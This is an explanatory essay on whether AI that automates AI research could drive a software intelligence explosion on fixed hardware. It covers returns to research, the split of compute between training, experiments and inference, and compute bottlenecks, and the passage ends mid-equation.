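# Hardware and compute limits on a software-driven intelligence explosion, and the role of very large training runs

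## How AI that improves AI depends on hardware

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Software here means everything in an AI system except the chips, including the training algorithms, the data, the code, and techniques such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Companies can change some software within days, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build, so improvement through software alone could be much faster than improvement that had to wait for new hardware. It would still depend on hardware at every step, because companies need chips to train each new model, test research ideas and run the AI systems that do the research. Limits on what a given stock of chips can do are among the main reasons to doubt that a software intelligence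 explosion would last long, or start at all.

The process is a loop. Researchers find a better way to build AI, and the improvement makes AI systems more capable, reduces the computation needed to run them, or both. If each system needs less computation, a company can run more of them on the same chips. Halving the computation per copy lets chips that ran 10,000 automated researchers run 20,000. If the systems are more capable, each copy does better research or takes over work that used to need a person. Either way, the company has more research labour and finds the next improvement sooner. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United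 States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

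Good's intelligence explosion could draw on new hardware at each step. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined asking the machine for a design "far more economical and larger" than its own, which combines better design with more equipment. In 1965 he guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. An explosion on existing chips is therefore a stronger claim than the one he defended.

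Even with new hardware, "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if each machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and the next three score 150, 175 and 187.5, so that each gain is half the size of the one before. If the pattern continues, every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 200.

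Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give two general reasons why Good's conclusion may fail. First, ideas may become harder to find, as they have in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has required more and more researchers. Second, the self-improvement loop may run short of an essential input, such as compute, data or human judgement.

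A shortage can also arise inside the software. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. A thousandfold improvement cuts it to 50.05, so overall efficiency never quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

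### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue about intelligence explosions often have different claims in mind. The definitions that Cunningham and colleagues propose help to keep them apart.

| Claim | Their term | Their definition, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps its own development | Feedback loop | The outputs of a system today become its inputs tomorrow |
| AI can do all of AI research | R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost |
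| Progress accelerates by itself | Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute |
| Capability becomes infinite | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

AI already helps its own development. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But such feedback is common in technology. For example, better chips run the tools that engineers use to design the next chips.

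Those figures also imply that people still do much of the work. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If AI becomes able to do all the research, regulation or slow adoption could still keep people in their jobs for a time.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a median guess that software progress would jump to 8 times its 2020–2024 pace when AI took over all the research at a company. Progress could then speed up further or fade, depending on whether the growing workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists express that balance as a single number, r, the returns to software research. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

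Acceleration could also begin before full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research in which people always keep some share of the tasks. Progress can still accelerate by itself, but only if that share shrinks fast enough and research output per unit of compute grows fast enough. Both are necessary because the remaining human tasks would limit progress if AI only became more efficient, and the company would have to spread the same chips over more and more work if AI only learned new tasks.

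AI's rapid progress in recent years is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because the inputs to AI development have also grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies two- to threefold.

Suppose software efficiency doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. If this continues forever, the doubling times add up to 48 months, so mathematically efficiency becomes infinite after four years. The standard equations produce infinite efficiency in a finite time whenever r stays above 1, which is why Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to theirs.

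Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects real infinities. An equation that reaches infinity may describe a long stretch of progress well and then break down near some limit. He also shows that acceleration need not lead to infinity, even mathematically. If successive doublings take 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, each is shorter than the last, but their total duration grows without bound, so the technology never becomes infinite in finite time. His equation dA/dt = A log A, where A is the level of the technology, gives growth of roughly this type.

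A software intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware, but not infinite capability, so arguments against infinite capability do not count against it. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the mathematical infinity.

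### Compute and effective compute

Compute means computing work, or the hardware capacity that supplies it. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Because the totals are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company uses 10²⁸ FLOP to train the first AI that can automate the company's research. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be two OOMs smaller.

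Better software lets a company reach the same capability with less training compute. When software efficiency, written A, doubles, the compute needed for a given capability halves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or nearly three orders of magnitude.

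Effective compute combines the two sources of progress by multiplying physical compute by software efficiency. Suppose a company develops software that is 3 times better, so that it needs only a third of the compute for the same result, and also trains its next model on 4 times as much compute. The new model has 3 × 4 = 12 times the effective compute of the old one: to match it with the old software, the company would have needed 12 times the old amount of compute. On fixed hardware the same software would have brought a gain of only 3. The multiplication treats software and chips as interchangeable, which is a simplification, since some methods pay off only in large training runs. (When Tadepalli writes "effective compute", he means something else, the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply.)

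Davidson and Houlden estimate that the effective compute behind leading models has grown about tenfold a year, and they credit half of recent progress to software and half to more compute. Because the two multiply, each contributes a factor of about 3.2 a year. If compute stopped growing, software would have to improve at twice its recent speed to keep AI progress at its recent pace. Achieving three years of overall progress in a single year would then take six years' worth of software progress.

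### One stock of chips, three uses

An AI company divides its chips among three uses. Training compute, T, is used to produce a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Experiment compute, E, is used to test research ideas, often through trial training runs whose weights the company never releases. Inference compute, K, is used to run finished models, both for customers and as automated researchers. On fixed hardware, T + E + K cannot grow, so more compute for one use means less for the others. If a company put most of its chips into one enormous training run, it would have few left for experiments or AI researchers until the run ended.

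AI companies already have to choose how to divide their compute between research and development, which includes training, and inference for users. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, a data project from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

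The training runs that produce released models use a small share of research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that they used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest. If that proportion held in 2025, these training runs used about a twentieth of all the company's compute. Epoch AI found a similarly small share of spending at all three companies it compared, though it cautions that spending is an imperfect measure of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after failed jobs, so their share of the computation is probably lower than their share of the spending.

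Anyone arguing about whether compute is a limit therefore has to specify which kind of compute they mean. Tadepalli models only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and he points out that his results cannot show whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden include experiment compute but hold it constant, and they assume that research labour rises in proportion to software quality.

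### What "fixed hardware" assumes

The fixed-hardware assumption is that the total number of available chips stays the same from when the loop takes off until it ends. A company could still move chips from one use to another.

Analysts assume fixed hardware mainly because software can be improved faster than chips can be produced. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training a new leading model takes about three months and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less, while getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. AI could also speed up chip design and production, but those feedback loops would be slower. Assuming fixed hardware also lets analysts study whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration, separately from the effects of buying more chips.

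The assumption that hardware stays fixed is more accurate the shorter the explosion is. With the total number of chips growing 3.3-fold a year, a company that kept a constant share would have about 35% more chips after three months, which is minor compared with a large software gain. After a year it would have more than three times as many, and the assumption would leave out a major source of progress. Davidson and Houlden therefore call the assumption conservative.

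It is less clearly conservative when analysts apply it to historical data. Measurements of software progress come from years when compute was growing fast, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to software may have depended on that growth. If so, software on a fixed stock of chips would improve more slowly than the measured rate.

### The possible limits

Some obstacles have little to do with chips, such as a shortage of training data or research tasks that AI cannot learn to do. Those that bear most directly on software progress with limited hardware are these:

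- Diminishing returns: each further improvement in software may take more research than the last.
- Experiment compute: researchers may have more ideas than they have chips to test them.
- Inference compute: the chips can run only so many AI researchers at once.
- Training time: each new model may take months to train, however quickly researchers work.
- Scale-dependent algorithms: some of the best methods may pay off only in training runs larger than the chips allow.
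- The size of training runs: a company can enlarge a run by taking chips from other uses only until it has none left to take.
- Hardware supply: new chips may arrive too slowly to relieve the other shortages.
- The effective limit of software: there is a greatest efficiency that any software could practically reach on given hardware.

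## Diminishing returns to software research

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation describing how research produces new technology. Most models of whether a growing AI workforce can outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements start from this equation.

### The law of motion

Applied to AI software, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = a × effort^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which software efficiency A rises, *a* is a constant, and effort combines everything that goes into research. Dividing by A turns the speed into a growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

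growth rate of A = a × effort^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) captures crowding. When ten teams work at once, some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, so ten times the effort brings less than ten times the progress. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, so doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The exponent β (beta) captures the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They set β at 0.25, so each doubling of A takes 19% longer than the one before if effort stays the same.

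They then split effort into research labour, L, and experiment compute, E:

effort = L^α × E^(1−α)

The exponent α (alpha), which they put at 0.5, is the weight of labour. This form assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute, which some economists doubt. With E fixed, doubling L multiplies the pace by 2^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 1.23.

Thinking faster helps more than adding copies. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The extra copies get in each other's way, so they multiply the pace by only 30^0.3, or 2.8. The extra speed causes no crowding and multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they give a factor of 15. Their median guess for the jump is lower, at 8, because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

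Ideas get harder to find in software, as they do in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Estimating idea production* (2024), a survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, among the studies suggesting that software progress does not accelerate when the research workforce stays the same size. Any acceleration has to come from growth in the workforce, which automation would provide.

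### From the law of motion to r

Suppose that people still do the research and that a company wants software to keep growing at a steady rate. Labour's contribution, L^(λα), then has to rise as fast as the difficulty, A^β. Each doubling of A therefore requires β/(λα) doublings of labour. Put the other way round, each doubling of labour pays for λα/β doublings of A, and that ratio is the returns to software research:

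r = λα/β

With Davidson and Houlden's values, r is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. Because r compares two growth rates, economists can estimate it using data from the years when people did the research.

After full automation, labour grows in proportion to the software level, A, so each doubling of software also doubles labour. If r is 1.2, keeping a steady pace requires only 0.83 of a doubling of labour for each doubling of software, and the extra labour speeds up progress. If r is 0.6, a steady pace requires 1.67 doublings of labour, so progress slows.

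To find out how quickly the pace changes, substitute a constant multiple of A for L in the growth equation and hold E constant. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λα−β). Davidson and Houlden write p for the product λα, which measures how strongly the pace responds to extra labour. Since β equals p/r, each doubling takes as long as the previous one multiplied by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

The value of p affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but only r determines which of the two happens.

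The table shows three cases with p = 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. If full automation makes progress 8 times faster, the first doubling takes 11.4 days.

| r | Exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
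| 0.6 | 0.3 × (1.67 − 1) = 0.2 | 15% longer | 40 days | 230 days |
| 1.2 | 0.3 × (0.83 − 1) = −0.05 | 3% shorter | 8 days | 98 days |
| 3 | 0.3 × (0.33 − 1) = −0.2 | 13% shorter | 3 days | 66 days |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better and would take 114 days at a constant pace. An r of 1.2 shortens this by only 16 days, because the pace doubles only after software has doubled 20 times, a millionfold improvement. Most of the speed in this case comes from the initial eightfold jump. Even with r at 0.9, below the threshold, the ten doublings would take only 127 days. With r at 3, by contrast, the pace doubles with every five doublings of software.

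The table holds r constant, whereas Davidson and Houlden let it fall as software approaches its limits. The rule also allows doubling times to shrink towards zero. Ord points out that this can happen only if the time to complete the whole loop also shrinks towards zero.

### How Davidson and Houlden estimate r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared growth in software efficiency in several areas of computing with growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster, which implies an r above 1. A few months later, Davidson and Houlden adjusted the measurement they trusted most for the conditions of a software intelligence explosion.

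| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start from image-recognition software | 1.4 | Data: training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, according to Epoch AI |
| Count gains in capability | 2.8 | Mixed: two kinds of evidence suggest multiplying by 1.7 or 2.5, and they choose 2 |
| Count improvements made after the main training | 4 | Judgement: they multiply by 1.45 |
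| Hold experiment compute constant | 3 | Judgement |
| Hold the scale of hardware constant | 1.7 | Mixed: two measured doubling times, and an interpretation of the gap between them |
| Let returns worsen until 2030 | 1.2 | Mostly judgement: it depends on a guess about the limits of software |

The capability step converts gains in training efficiency into an equivalent increase in the number of copies, which is the unit the feedback loop needs. A company that can train the same model with half the compute can instead use all its compute to train a better model, which may be more valuable than having twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If the other steps stay in proportion, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of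 1.0, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5.

The next increase accounts for improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompting and the software tools around a model. Davidson and Houlden give reasons to expect a gain from these, but no measurement to support the factor of 1.45. Without this factor, the final figure would be about 0.8.

They then cut r from 4 to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing. Their equation could justify a cut to 2. If experiment compute used to grow as fast as the number of researchers, and labour has a weight of 0.5, then half of past progress came from compute growth. The final figure would again be about 0.8. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments use nearly as much compute as the largest current models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of these experiments that researchers can run has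 never grown much.

The correction for hardware scale uses two measurements of progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI used a different method and found a doubling every 9 months. Davidson and Houlden suspect that the faster figure includes easy discoveries that became available only because researchers kept moving to larger machines. They multiply r by 9/16, attributing the whole gap to scale.

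For the last step, they guess that software can improve by about ten OOMs before it reaches its limits, and that r falls evenly to zero along the way, by 0.17 per OOM. They expect about three OOMs of progress by 2030, so they subtract 0.5.

The resulting estimate of r has a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% probability that r starts above 1. The evidence supports little more confidence than this, because several of the judgements behind the estimate could each move the median below 1.

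Davidson and Houlden also check what happens if software research reduces the compute needed to run models but doesn't make them more capable. Research on how best to divide training compute between model size and data implies that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of between two and four. That lowers the starting value from 1.4 to about 1. Other ways of running models more efficiently, such as storing their weights at lower precision, raise it to between 1 and 2. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even on this narrow definition. But the check leaves out the three downward steps in the table, which would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in the same proportions. The case for acceleration on fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on software research also making AI researchers more capable.

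### A calibration from capability scores

Instead of assuming that research labour rises in proportion to software, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort AI progress has actually added so far. They express the answer through elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output for each 1% change in an input. Progress in software efficiency accelerates by itself if

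(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The return to research resembles r, except that effort includes experiment compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Software efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year in their data, so the ratio is about 1.

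They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. Across models, doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points. They assume doubling software efficiency has the same effect, since either doubles effective compute. In the units of their formula, this response is 6.5.

The remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Over the 4.5 points that come with a doubling of software, this compounds to a doubling of research effort, enough for the next software doubling to take no longer than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more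 productive.

The available figures suggest a weaker response. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, staff surveyed for the report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made them about four times faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling software would increase research effort by a little under 50%, but acceleration requires a 100% increase.

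Even 9% is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the speed-up, and faster engineers do not make experiments run faster. If labour has half the weight in research, as Davidson and Houlden assume, four times the labour only doubles total effort, and the gain falls to 4.4% a point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, it would have been 19% a point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be increasing, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration over the period they examined, but they don't rule out that it will become strong enough soon.

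### How fast software improves

The threshold of 15% depends on the estimate that software efficiency triples each year, and estimates of that rate differ widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining efficiency grows faster for larger models, at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Other estimates cover the whole process of building a model, including the later stages of training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put this broader rate at 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), puts it at tenfold.

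These rates lead to very different conclusions if everything else in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues stays the same, including threefold yearly growth in research effort.

| Estimate | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
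| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Anson Ho | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% derived from Anthropic's staff survey would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if efficiency grows tenfold a year, but well short of enough if it grows threefold. The growth rate also affects the size of the initial jump. If full automation made progress 8 times faster, a year of it would multiply efficiency by about 6,600 starting from the threefold rate, and by 100 million starting from the tenfold rate.

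The estimates differ partly over whether to count later training stages, which have contributed a great deal to recent models. But the two estimates for the whole process still differ by a factor of almost three. Software progress is hard to measure mainly because nobody observes it directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers estimate how much of the rise in capability comes from extra training compute and credit the rest to software. Companies have published little about the training compute of models released since 2024, and if outsiders guess too low, they credit software with gains that came from compute.

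Past software progress may also have been fast partly because of gains that researchers cannot repeat. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. For example, filtering poor text out of the training data seems to bring a one-time improvement. Making better data for the later stages of training is more open-ended, and AI could take over much of that work.

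### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to remain very fast. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figure of 9% a point implies that the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

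Lower but plausible inputs to the same formula give a result within Naam's range. In a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the upper figure is spread over the same 16 ECI points and labour is given half the weight in research, the loop is about 7 times too weak. Whether the loop is nearly strong enough or far too weak therefore depends largely on how much AI really adds to research, which companies have measured mainly by asking their staff.

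As evidence, Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On those figures, each doubling of AI use yielded roughly 7% more experiments. But a count of experiments is a poor measure of research, because better planning could make each experiment more informative, and a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments however useful the AI was.

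The follow-up also questions whether the exponent λ is constant. Models of an intelligence explosion usually assume that a given percentage increase in researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Naam reads the experiments on large teams of AI agents as showing a weaker effect, with each doubling of the team adding the same small gain in its ability to solve hard problems, or even less. If research worked this way, λ would fall towards zero as the workforce grew, and the loop would stall. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, likewise predicts more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute.

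Still, AI research consists of many separate problems, and Naam agrees that more agents can solve many problems sooner. Human researchers also get in each other's way, and estimates of r from past research already include that loss. Poor teamwork among AI agents would lower r only to the extent that they work together worse than people do. Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 already allows for heavy losses. Naam's criticism applies more strongly to Chan and colleagues, who by his account assume that doubling research labour multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.6.

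Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, discusses Naam's view alongside that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. If he is right, full automation may come soon and bring a large initial jump. But a large workforce does not show that r is above 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, conclude from their model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

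### Signs of acceleration since September 2026

In September Naam could also argue that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), in The Indian Express, reports that scores on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

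Davidson and Houlden assume that training compute previously supplied half of progress in the field as a whole. If the same was true of Anthropic, and compute kept contributing at the same rate, software progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast to produce that result.

The finding considerably weakens Naam's claim and helps explain why he saw no acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a single step up. The acceleration becomes clear when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released.

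OpenAI's newer figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for running models, so people remain central to the research.

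METR qualifies its estimate by noting that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes some critics who make that complaint and others who observe that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

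The objection about spending matters most for a software intelligence explosion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up research by giving more chips to experiments and AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on AI companies' spending on running models for research. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent acceleration would have happened on a fixed stock of chips.

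## Limits on compute for experiments

Researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will improve an AI system, so they have to test them, usually by training a model. A company that automated its research on a fixed stock of chips might soon have far more ideas than it could test. Diminishing returns would make the shortage of compute worse, because each further improvement would tend to take more experiments. The company could get more out of its chips for a while by planning its experiments better. Once it had planned them as well as possible, progress would slow down, no matter how many automated researchers it had.

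People who work on AI take this objection seriously. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips. They still guessed that AI progress would become between 2 and 20 times as fast. Much of the debate since then has been about where in this range the true figure lies.

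### Why scarce compute can cap the pace of progress

The law of motion in the previous section combined labour and experiment compute as L^α × E^(1−α). In that form, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, labour can always make up for missing compute. With α at 0.5, a hundred times the labour brings ten times the effort, however few chips there are. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, drops that assumption:

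effort = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), through σ = 1/(1−ρ). As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one makes the other less useful.

Suppose today's labour and experiment compute are both set to 1, and only labour grows. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L rises, leaving only the compute term. Effort therefore approaches a ceiling of (1−α)^(1/ρ), which is 2^(1/|ρ|) with equal weights.

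| σ | ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses this function to state the objection precisely, then argues against it. He treats effort as the pace of software progress, so a ceiling of 32 means progress could never exceed 32 times today's pace. If crowding also applied, with λ at 0.6, the same ceiling would be 8. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

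Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses American manufacturing as its example. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital there, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. The essay concedes that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. As circumstantial evidence, it notes that among the software fields it considers, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year.

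Acceleration would end well before progress reached the ceiling. When ρ is negative, labour's weight in research falls as labour becomes plentiful. Starting from equal weights, it is

L^ρ / (L^ρ + 1)

and r falls in proportion. Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 drops to 1 when labour's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.42. At ρ = −0.4, this happens once labour has grown 2.3-fold, and at ρ = −0.2, once it has grown 5.4-fold. This may be the reasoning behind Epoch AI's claim that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software-only explosion within less than an order of magnitude of improvement, which Davidson says he could not trace.

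After the 900-fold increase in labour that the interviewers described, r would be about 0.5 at ρ = −0.2 and 0.8 at ρ = −0.1. Full automation would still bring a large jump, to about 10 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2, but progress would slow down from there. For r to stay above 1 after such an increase, it would have to start well above 1.2, or ρ would have to lie within about 0.05 of zero. A high ceiling is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration. (All of these figures assume that better software does not make experiments cheaper, which is the most disputed assumption in the debate.)

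The equal weights are also a guess. Ho and Whitfill (2025) reason in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that in a competitive market an input's weight should match its share of spending. They put compute's share of research spending at 59% to 75%. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling falls from 32 to under 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from 6 to under 3 at ρ = −0.4.

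Labour's weight matters even without a ceiling. At ρ = 0, r equals that weight times λ/β, so a weight of one third makes r a third of what it would be if compute were ignored. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns before this correction lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Dividing these estimates by three puts them all below 1. Chan and colleagues use the uncorrected figures when they calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, provided no other bottleneck emerges. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, the lower weight for labour would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.8.

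### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages, and the strength of this response reveals how easily compute replaces labour:

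ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using more than twice as much compute per employee, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which would mean labour can replace compute very easily.

They then tried a different definition of the scarce input. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number that a company can run is

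N = x × E/T

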